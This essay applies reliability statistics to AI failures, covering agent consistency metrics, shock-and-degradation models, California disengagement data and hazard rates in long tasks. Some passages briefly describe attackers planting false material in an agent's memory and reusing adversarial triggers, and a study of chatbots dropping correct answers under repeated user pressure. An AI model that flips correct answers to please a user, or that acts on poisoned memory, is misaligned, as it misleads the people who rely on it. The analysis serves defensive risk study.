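A jump in a pass-or-fail score doesn't establish that the underlying quantity also jumped. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves this for an underlying score that rises in arbitrarily small steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of metric, prompt or subset of the data. Engineers investigating an incident can do the same, for example by checking whether the scores behind the labels showed a trend before the failure.

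But the debate over emergence is about differences between models, or between stages of one model's training, while a sudden failure usually involves one fixed model and one input. Even if average performance improves smoothly as models grow, a particular model can still fail on a username that was almost absent from its training data.

A smooth underlying quantity also gives no warning unless someone can follow it over time. If an attacker alters a photograph, its score may change smoothly between the original and the altered version, but the factory receives only the altered version and so has no series of falling scores to monitor. The factory can track the effect of dust on the lens because its own photographs pass through every stage of the decline.

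A failure can be just as serious when a graded metric gives the agent a high score. An agent that completes 999 steps of a bank transfer correctly and then sends the money to the wrong account has still failed. The all-or-nothing score is therefore the right one for the customer, although the graded score is more useful to an engineer who wants to predict the next failure.

### Measuring consistency and robustness in agents

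A replay is easier to interpret if engineers already know how much an agent's results vary. Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 metrics for this and related properties. For outcome consistency, they run each of T tasks several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p̂. They then calculate

consistency = the average over all T tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to an agent's consistency score if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both have 60 percent accuracy. The first always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 60 percent chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.04 over a very large number of runs. The first agent's failures will recur in a replay, and its operator can keep it away from the tasks it can't do.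 The second agent's failures will often disappear when someone tries to reproduce them.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which makes random behaviour look more consistent than it is. With five runs, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average. They also measured whether agents took similar actions in a similar order and used similar amounts of time and money.

The robustness score was an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9. The altered conditions were tool failures with a probability of 0.2, changes to the format of data and tool interfaces, and five rewordings of each task that kept its meaning. They did not include adversarial attacks.

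The 15 models they list, which include two settings of GPT-5.2, came out between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 (both settings), o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo
- **Google:** Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku

The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and barely any on GAIA.

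Larger models were generally more robust, and their stated confidence matched their results better. But smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' results vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, so they may not hold for other kinds of work. Testing only one level of tool failure also can't show whether performance declines smoothly or collapses as conditions get worse.

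*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested agents with tool-error rates of 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent. The share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply. The way these two measures are calculated could explain much of the difference. If an agent's success rate per attempt falls from 95 to 85 percent, its chance of at least one success in three stays above 99 percent, while its chance of three successes falls from 86 to 61 percent.

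*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent in all ten. Its results therefore varied between attempts on about 42 percent of the tasks. An engineer would learn very little from replaying a failure on one of these tasks only once.

### Newer models on easy questions

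More recently, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in families of four close variants. They tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had collected the questions. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly in a single attempt. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 85.8 percent.

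This is also an all-or-nothing score, but the size of the fall indicates how the mistakes were distributed. If each answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure was much higher, which implies that mistakes were concentrated in certain questions or families. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Many of these failures should therefore recur in a replay.

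Models fail more often on these questions than in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly.

Newer agents still fail often on longer tasks. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents running on leading models failed to fully complete about four in ten everyday office tasks in a test called ShellBench. A completion rate like this doesn't distinguish repeatable faults from random ones, so an operator would need to run each task several times to tell them apart.

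The table compares the usual signs of sudden and gradual failure. An incident can show signs of both, as the broken gear did.

| | Sudden failure | Gradual failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A particular input or an unusual combination of conditions | Drift, a series of updates or accumulated errors |
| **Warning** | None from ordinary checks, though a similar case may have failed before | A trend in accuracy, scores or the mix of inputs |
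| **Spread across inputs** | Concentrated in inputs that share the trigger | Slightly more errors across many inputs |
| **Repeatability** | The same input fails again on the same version, either every time or at a steady rate | Fresh samples show the decline again; the original test set shows it only if the system changed |
| **Recovery** | The next input often succeeds, but the fault remains until someone fixes it | Performance usually stays low until someone retrains or repairs the system, or conditions change back |

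## Which statistical models describe the two kinds together?

The broken gear got past a classifier whose accuracy was already falling, so the factory faced both kinds of failure at once. Reliability engineers describe such cases with models of competing failures, in which several causes act at the same time and the system fails from whichever comes first.

### Soft and hard failures

In the standard model, a soft failure occurs when accumulated damage crosses a fixed limit. Shocks such as jolts or power surges also arrive at random, and a strong enough shock causes a hard failure at once, however little the system has degraded. *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (Song, Yousefi and colleagues, 2019) models the shocks as a Poisson process, which means they arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate, λ.

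Let p be the chance that a shock causes a hard failure. The chance of exactly m shocks by time t is e^(−λt) × (λt)^m / m!, and the system survives all of them with probability (1 − p)^m. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every m gives e^(−λpt), the chance of no hard failure by time t. If shocks have no effect on the degradation, X(t), the chance of surviving both causes is a product:

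S(t) = P(X(t) < H) × e^(−λpt)

Here H is the limit at which soft failure occurs.

Mercier and Pham (2014), in *A random shock model with mixed effect*, add a third cause, accidental failures that happen at some background rate without any shock. In their example, a cable car's cable corrodes, its pulley can break by accident, and every trip stresses both parts. They reserve "sudden failure" for accidents like the pulley's and call a failure from a fatal shock "traumatic". The IEC definition of sudden failure is broader and would normally include both, because examining the cable car beforehand would not reveal either.

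Even a soft failure can be sudden in the IEC sense. If one jolt raises a cable's damage from well below its limit to above it, nobody could have predicted the failure by measuring the cable beforehand.

| Part of the model | In a cable car | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation, X(t) | Corrosion of the cable | Accuracy lost to drift |
| Limit, H | The most corrosion that is still safe | The largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
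| Shock | A jolt during a trip | A trigger, whether adversarial or innocent |
| Chance that a shock is fatal, p | The chance that the jolt breaks something | The chance that the model fails on the trigger |
| Background failure | The pulley breaks without a jolt | A server crashes for reasons unrelated to the input |

Two of Song and colleagues' assumptions fit AI poorly. They assume that a shock causes a hard failure when its size exceeds a threshold, but a tiny adversarial change can reverse a model's answer, so for AI it is easier to estimate p directly. They also model wear as a gamma process, whose random steps can only add damage, whereas a classifier's accuracy can recover if the inputs become easier. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) lists other options, including the Wiener process, which can move in both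 directions and so seems a better fit for accuracy.

Hong, Lian and colleagues also adapt the shock part of the model to AI. They divide disruptive events into types, such as unfamiliar objects, poor sensor data and attacks, and write the overall failure rate as

λ(t) = λ₁(t) × p₁ + λ₂(t) × p₂ + … + λₖ(t) × pₖ

The hazard is the same sum as before, with inputs grouped by type. The arrival rates, λⱼ, depend on the environment, and the chances of failure, pⱼ, depend on the model. Separating them is useful because a company can measure pⱼ in a laboratory but has to measure λⱼ where it uses the system.

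### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a program to read invoices and schedule payments. The program files 95 percent of invoices under the right heading, and staff correct the rest at little cost. Drift lowers this accuracy by 0.5 percentage points a month, and the company accepts anything down to 90 percent. The program will reach that limit after ten months, which is a soft failure.

The program can also fail suddenly by paying the wrong account. It handles 100,000 invoices a month, one in 100,000 is a trigger for this mistake, and half of triggers cause it. The company should then expect

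100,000 × (1/100,000) × 0.5 = 0.5 sudden failures a month

Over ten months, the program would make an average of five wrong payments, so the chance of having none is e^(−5), or 0.67 percent. The program will almost certainly pay a wrong account before its accuracy reaches the limit. The company would not be able to see this risk in its monthly accuracy figures, because even if each wrong payment counted as a filing error, 0.5 errors in 100,000 invoices would lower accuracy by only 0.0005 percentage points.

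| Months in use | Accuracy | Chance of no sudden failure so far | The same, if triggers were ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 22% | 86% |
| 5 | 92.5% | 8% | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.7% | 61% |

The best use of the company's money depends on which cause of failure is likely to come first. Halving the rate of drift would give the program 20 months before it reached its limit, but the table's figures for sudden failure would stay the same. Removing half the triggers would raise the chance of ten months without a wrong payment from 0.7 to 8 percent. Song and colleagues recommend a second, stricter limit, at which the owner replaces a degrading system before it fails. If the company retrained its program when its accuracy fell to 92 percent, it would avoid the soft failure, but it should still expect three wrong payments in the six months before then.

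In practice the drift would be less regular. If accuracy fell by 0.5 points a month on average, with a typical variation of 0.2 points from month to month, a gamma process would give about a one in five chance of reaching the limit by the end of month nine. The company could track the decline and adjust this forecast, but it could not do the same for the next wrong payment, because under a constant rate the chance is the same every month.

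### When triggers leave damage behind

The product formula assumes that a trigger either causes a failure or has no effect. This is accurate for a classifier with fixed weights, which processing an odd photograph doesn't change. But an agent with a memory may store something from the input. Pan and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers planted false material in an agent's memory or document library, where it could influence the agent's later actions.

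Song and colleagues deal with lasting damage by letting each shock add a random amount, Y, to the degradation. The chance of survival becomes

S(t) = the sum, over all m, of (1 − p)^m × P(X(t) + Y₁ + … + Yₘ < H) × e^(−λt) × (λt)^m / m!

The number of shocks now affects both kinds of failure, so the sum no longer splits into one factor for drift and another for shocks. If Y is always zero, the sum reduces to the product formula.

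Suppose the payments program keeps a memory, and each trigger it survives leaves a false entry that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. It survives one trigger every two months on average. Without these entries, its accuracy after seven months would be 91.5 percent, above the limit of 90 percent. With them, there is a 68 percent chance that accuracy has already fallen to the limit, even if the program has made no wrong payment. An engineer who measured drift in a laboratory, where no triggers occurred, would predict the soft failure months too late.

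In Mercier and Pham's model, a non-fatal shock can raise both the degradation and the background failure rate. They prove that if the distribution of each effect stays the same, the system tends to last longer when the two effects are more strongly linked. This is because the worst damage of both kinds then comes from the same few shocks, so more of it overlaps and the remaining shocks do less harm.

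In these models, the chance that a shock is fatal can also change with the system's age. For the payments program, drift might narrow the margins on unusual invoices, so a trigger that would have been harmless in January causes a wrong payment in October. If the chance that a trigger causes a wrong payment rose steadily from 0.5 to 1 over ten months, the company should expect 7.5 wrong payments instead of five.

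Drift can also increase the number of triggers, as when the low autumn sun produced more reflections at the factory. *Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject to Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (Yousefi and Coit, 2019) models systems in which shocks speed up degradation and degradation leads to more shocks. Its example is a hydraulic valve that wears down and can also jam.

### What an attacker changes

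A Poisson process with a constant rate reasonably describes invoices that happen to be odd, but an attacker chooses how many triggers to send and when. If someone discovers a trigger for the payments program and sends enough copies to make up one request in 100, the program receives 1,000 triggers a month. Half of them cause failures, so the company should expect 500 wrong payments a month. That is a thousand times as many as before, even though neither the program nor its accuracy on ordinary invoices has changed.

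Even 500 may be too low, because the figure of one half was an average over all triggers. If the program always fails on some triggers and never on others, an attacker can keep reusing one that works, which raises p to 1 and the expected number of failures to 1,000. If the program's answers are partly random and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of causing a wrong payment, the attacker can keep trying, and five independent attempts will produce at least one wrong payment 97 percent of the time.

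Attempts by the same attacker depend on each other, since each one provides information for the next. Yousefi and Coit reject the Poisson process for their valve for a related reason, which is that new shocks depend on how many have already arrived. They use a model in which the arrival rate after i shocks is

(1 + η × i) × the base rate

In the paper's example η is 0.2, so five shocks double the rate. With a base rate of one trigger a month, the model averages 32 triggers in ten months, compared with 10 under a Poisson process. The wait for the first trigger is the same in both models, so a quiet first month would not help the company tell them apart. A real attacker's rate would probably jump as soon as they found something that worked, instead of rising by a fixed fraction each time.

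Errors that no attacker caused can also trigger other errors. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study of self-driving software in which errors in one module, such as object detection, led to errors in others. A statistical model with a term for this spread fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent.

Song and colleagues assume that components hit by the same shock survive or fail independently, but identical copies of a program share the same faults. If 20 companies run the payments program, an attacker who finds a trigger for one copy can use it against all of them, and 500 failures a month at each company would total 10,000.

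Past records are a poor guide to this risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month of an attack that causes 500 failures, and other months average 0.5 failures. The long-run average is then about 5.5 failures a month, but there is a 79 percent chance that two years pass without an attack. A company with that record would estimate the rate at about 0.5 failures a month, one-eleventh of the long-run average.

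The monthly counts would also vary far more than a Poisson model allows. Their variance would be about 450 times their mean, whereas a Poisson model requires the two to be equal. Hong, Lian and colleagues' framework can give attacks a separate arrival rate, but the analyst still has to supply that rate, and records from months without attacks don't show what it is.

### Counting repeated failures

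The survival formula covers only the first failure, so it would leave out about four of the five wrong payments the company expects in ten months. Statisticians use the term "recurrent events" for failures that can happen repeatedly in the same system. According to Hong, Lian and colleagues, AI software mainly produces recurrent-event data, while failure times and degradation measurements come mainly from hardware.

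The usual model for recurrent events is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a Poisson process whose rate can change over time. The expected number of failures between two dates is the area under the rate curve between them. A single curve can therefore describe both sudden and gradual changes, since each event may come without warning while the rate slowly rises or falls.

Software engineers often expect the rate to fall, because programmers fix the faults that failures reveal. One common formula, the Musa-Okumoto model, is

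λ(t) = a / (1 + a × b × t)

Here a is the starting rate and b determines how quickly it falls. If b is zero, the rate stays constant. Traditional software models often assume that enough testing and fixing will remove nearly all failures. Hong, Lian and colleagues doubt this holds for AI, because some of a model's errors may be impossible to remove. They point to a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds a constant failure rate to a falling one, so the total never drops below the constant part.

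Fixes also violate an assumption of some hardware models. Mercier and Pham prove that, under certain conditions, a used system has no better prospects than a new one. One set of conditions requires that shocks arrive at a constant rate and never become less likely to be fatal. If developers keep removing triggers, an AI system in use for two years may be safer than it was at launch.

### The California disengagements

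Pan and colleagues applied a recurrent-event model to the 479 disengagements from two years of road tests in California by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. During these tests, a person sat in the driver's seat and could take over. For each company, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven that month × e^(α + βt)

e^α sets the company's starting rate per mile, and e^β is the factor by which the rate changes each month. A β of −0.072 means the rate falls by about 7 percent a month.

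Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, while Zoox's rate was seven times as high. The mileage comes from an earlier study of the same events, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021).

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% range for the change | Variance relative to Poisson |
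|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% | 1.12 |

The last column compares the scatter of the monthly counts with the scatter expected from a Poisson process. For each month, Pan and colleagues squared the difference between the observed and expected counts and divided it by the expected count. They then divided the sum of these results by the number of months, reduced to allow for the fitted parameters. A value of 1 means the counts vary as much as expected under a Poisson process. Waymo's varied twice as much and Pony AI's three times as much, so an ordinary Poisson analysis would overstate the precision of their estimated trends.

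To correct for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error by the square root of the value in the last column. Waymo's standard error rose from 0.011 to 0.016, so its estimated β of −0.021 went from almost two standard errors below zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement, to only 1.3 below. They conclude that Cruise and Pony AI improved measurably per mile, and that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

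The correction allows for the extra variance but doesn't identify its cause. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may have clustered in certain months, or that the companies changed their routes or fleets. Differences between individual cars are a less likely explanation, because Hong, Min and colleagues tested for them and found almost none. Something that affected many cars in the same month, such as a software release, would fit both findings.

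Hong, Min and colleagues reported a more positive result for Waymo, with its rate falling from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles over the two years. They fitted curves to the records of individual vehicles, whereas Pan and colleagues assumed the same percentage change every month. The published parameters for Waymo's best-fitting standard curve imply that the rate rose from about 0.08 to 0.09 in the first eight months and then fell to 0.06. The early rise is uncertain, but if it was real, a single monthly trend would average the rise and the fall and show little change.

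Pony AI's improvement, the largest of the four, also calls for some caution. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove very little, which produced a starting rate of around 10 per 1,000 miles. Much of the later decline could therefore reflect early problems with those two vehicles. Zoox's flat trend is uncertain because the company drove so few miles.

### Why disengagements are a weak measure of danger

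The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required it. The number of disengagements therefore depends on the human driver's judgement as well as on the software. Pan and colleagues note that it leaves out dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over.

Suppose two companies each test their cars for a million miles, and each company's cars make ten dangerous mistakes. The first company's cautious drivers catch nine of the mistakes and also take control 90 times when nothing is wrong, so the company reports 99 disengagements. The second company's drivers catch five mistakes and take control unnecessarily five times, so it reports ten. The second company's record looks about ten times better, although its drivers missed five mistakes and the first company's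 missed one.

California has since abandoned the measure. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in the *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) adds that the reports were never designed for comparing companies. Companies also did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits, so a company could report fewer disengagements as it moved vehicles from testing to regular service.

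California adopted replacement rules in April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. In tests with a human driver on board, a takeover counts as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the software from driving reliably. This excludes most precautionary takeovers, but some dangerous behaviour involves no malfunction that a driver or the software would notice. A driverless taxi that moves off smoothly past a stopped school bus has no driver to disengage it and may not brake hard or get stuck. The violation would be recorded only if someone saw it, such as a police officer, who can now issue the company a notice.

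## Do failures in long conversations and tasks come from shocks or from accumulation?

A chatbot may answer a question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user challenges it for the sixth time. That last challenge may have been a shock that would have reversed the answer at any point, or the pressure may have built up over all six. The same question applies to an agent that makes its first mistake 300 steps into a task. The hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays constant if shocks arrive at a constant rate and leave no damage, but rises if damage accumulates. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how the hazard changes during conversations and tasks, though this is harder than it seems.

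### Conversations under pressure

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models from 2024 and 2025. It used the MT-Consistency benchmark, introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 700 multiple-choice questions in 39 subjects and kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. The user then sent up to eight messages challenging that answer. One message only asked "Are you sure?", while others insulted the model, claimed expertise or suggested a wrong option. A conversation counted as failed at the model's first wrong answer, and as surviving if the model gave no wrong answer by round eight.

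The researchers turned each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. Writing e(t) for the embedding of message t, they defined three kinds of drift:

- prompt-to-prompt drift = 1 − cos(e(t−1), e(t))
- context-to-prompt drift = 1 − cos(average of all earlier embeddings, e(t))
- cumulative drift = the sum of prompt-to-prompt drift from round 2 to round t

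Drift here means a change in the user's messages within one conversation, not in a system's inputs over months. Prompt-to-prompt drift corresponds to a shock, and cumulative drift to a slow build-up.

To link drift to failure, the researchers used several statistical models, including the Cox model:

hazard in round t = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × prompt-to-prompt drift + β₂ × context-to-prompt drift + β₃ × cumulative drift + other terms)

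The baseline h₀(t) can take any shape. Each e^β is a hazard ratio, the factor by which the hazard changes when that kind of drift rises by one unit. For prompt-to-prompt drift, the ratio was about 1.2 for Gemini, 2.3 for GPT-OSS, 2.8 for Qwen and 3.2 for Llama 4. It was highest for GPT-4o, at 4.6 or 4.7 depending on the version of the paper. The ratios ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 for context-to-prompt drift and from about 0.2 to 0.8 for cumulative drift. Li and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes are catastrophic and that gradual change protects a conversation.

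If the researchers entered drift as their equation shows, the hazard ratio for GPT-4o doesn't support their statement that even small jumps sharply raise the risk. One unit of drift would be the full difference between a pair of identical messages and a pair with nothing in common, and a rise of 0.1 would increase the hazard by only about 17 percent.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a sudden change from the effect of what the new message contains. If the user asks "Are you sure?" and then pretends to agree while naming a wrong option, drift is high, but the second message is also more misleading. The subject never changes, because every message challenges the same answer.

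### Is cumulative drift really protective?

Cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues. Suppose each message after the first adds 0.5, and every round has a 20 percent chance of failure whatever the user writes. A conversation that fails in round 2 ends with a total of 0.5, and one that fails in round 8 ends with 3.5. An analyst who compared these totals would conclude that drift makes conversations last longer, although it has no effect in this example.

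This problem affects the study's accelerated failure time models, which predict the logarithm of the time to failure from one summary of drift per conversation. The best model correctly ranked 87 percent of pairs of conversations by survival time. One of the models had a mean squared error of 0.000 in round 8, which would be a perfect forecast. Total drift may have revealed how long each conversation lasted, though the result could also come from how the score treats conversations that reach the final round. The Cox models had an error of about 0.45 in the same round, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50 percent chance.

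The Cox models compare conversations in the same round, so they avoid this bias if the drift measure is updated every round. But the surviving conversations still differ from those that have already failed. If a model has kept its answer through several abrupt changes, it probably answers that question reliably, and the hazard in the next round will be low for that reason. The study's basic Cox model includes a term for such hidden differences, but the equation that gives separate hazard ratios for each language model does not.

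The measures also overlap, because a jump in the latest message raises prompt-to-prompt and cumulative drift together. We can rewrite the two terms as

β₁ × prompt-to-prompt drift(t) + β₃ × cumulative drift(t) = (β₁ + β₃) × prompt-to-prompt drift(t) + β₃ × cumulative drift(t−1)

The ratio for a new jump is therefore the product of the two published ratios. For GPT-4o, that product is between about 0.9 and 3.8, given the range for cumulative drift. Context-to-prompt drift would usually rise too, which would raise the total again. The "protective" coefficient describes only jumps that the conversation has already survived.

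Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues report that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. The accompanying figures differ for each statistical model, so the paper may have mislabeled the groups, which may reflect predicted risk rather than cumulative drift. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence that gradual change protects a conversation.

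The study is also weak evidence that risk accelerates. The researchers infer this from a test that rejected constant hazard ratios for prompt-to-prompt drift (p = 0.032). That result implies that the effect of an abrupt message varies between rounds, but the overall hazard could still be rising, falling or flat.

The study's warning monitor may be useful even if these explanations are wrong, because drift can predict failure without causing it. Drift depends only on the user's messages, so the monitor can calculate it before the model replies. In a test on 140 conversations, the monitor flagged 76 percent of the 88 that failed and 19 percent of the 52 that survived, so about 87 percent of its warnings were correct.

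However, most of the conversations in this test failed. In a service where 1 percent of conversations fail, the same monitor would give 76 correct warnings and 1,881 false ones per 10,000 conversations, so only about 4 percent of its warnings would be correct. The test included just 52 conversations that did not fail, so the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 32 percent. Newer models may also respond differently to this kind of pressure.

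### Does one mistake lead to another?

A more direct test for accumulation is to change a model's history and keep everything else the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words a whole number each, between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

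All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an early mistake did not by itself make later turns wrong.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This is good evidence of accumulation because the researchers controlled the number of past errors. They call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue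 the pattern of the preceding text. Larger models were no less prone to it.

Models that reasoned before answering largely did not show the effect, and they could also complete far more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3 failed to complete even four steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money may therefore bring the weakness back. The experiment covers only errors that stay in the model's context, so it can't rule out other kinds of accumulation, such as an agent's damaged files or false memories.

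### Half-lives for agents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of a task by the time a person needs to do it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed treating this horizon, T₅₀, as a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

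S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The formula follows if an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data.

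This is a pure shock model. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent of those.

Ord abandoned the constant hazard for agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He did so after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January. A Weibull curve has the form

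S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant when k is 1, rises when k is larger and falls when k is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. They clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, the hazard after 100 minutes is only 40 percent of the hazard after 10 minutes.

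The choice of curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. Suppose an agent succeeds at ten-hour tasks 50 percent of the time. With a constant hazard, it could do tasks of up to 8.7 minutes with 99 percent reliability. With a Weibull curve and a k of 0.6, this 99 percent horizon would be 31 seconds. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull does. Ord therefore considers these horizons deeply uncertain.

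### A falling curve without a falling hazard

METR's curves combine many tasks, and mixing easy tasks with hard ones can make a curve decline even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks with a hazard of 0.1 per step and 1,000 hard tasks with a hazard of 0.5.

| Step | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Failures at this step | Pooled hazard |
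|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 + 500 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 90 + 250 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 810 | 250 | 81 + 125 | 0.19 |

No task's hazard has fallen. The hard tasks fail first, so most of the remaining tasks are easy. The pooled hazard can fall even if every task's hazard rises. If the hazards in the three steps were 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 for the easy tasks and 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 for the hard ones, the pooled hazards would be 0.30, 0.27 and 0.23.

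Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculates how much it matters. If tasks may differ in difficulty in any way, a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with every value of k within tasks from 0.6 upwards, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.53. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

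Mixing also complicates *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the study in which agents chose at each step between deferring and claiming. Its design copies the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. It covers 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps with eight models, most of them small or old by late 2026. About 6.2 percent of runs ended with a claim at the first step. Roughly another 11 percent ended later, an average hazard of only 0.7 percent per step.

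The runs don't show that an agent becomes more patient after getting through the first step, because they cover different models and conditions. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had nearly flat hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B had an early peak, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both an early and a late peak. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult. Once many of the agents acting as children have claimed, the remaining runs look more patient even if no individual agent has changed.

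Even the results for a single model combine 64 sets of conditions, so an early peak could come from a few of them. A late peak is harder to explain this way, because mixing constant hazards can't make the pooled hazard rise, and it suggests that something changed for some agents as the end approached. The rules also allowed agents to claim at any time, so a claim is a weaker sign of failure than a wrong payment or a wrong answer.

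### What repeated runs add

Running an agent on the same task more than once helps to separate differences in task difficulty from a hazard that changes during the task. If a task's hazard is constant, two independent attempts are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a task twice as long with the same hazard. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two attempts at the same task both get through the first step 53 percent of the time, the average of 0.9² and 0.5², and a single attempt gets through two steps equally often.

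For a Weibull hazard within tasks, Zhao shows that the chance that both attempts succeed is

S(2^(1/k) × t)

When k is 2, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a task as in one attempt at a task 1.4 times as long, and when k is 0.6, the longer task is 3.2 times as long. Researchers can therefore estimate k by comparing how often an agent succeeds once with how often it succeeds twice. The method requires attempts at any given task to be independent, and the spread of difficulty to be the same for short and long tasks.

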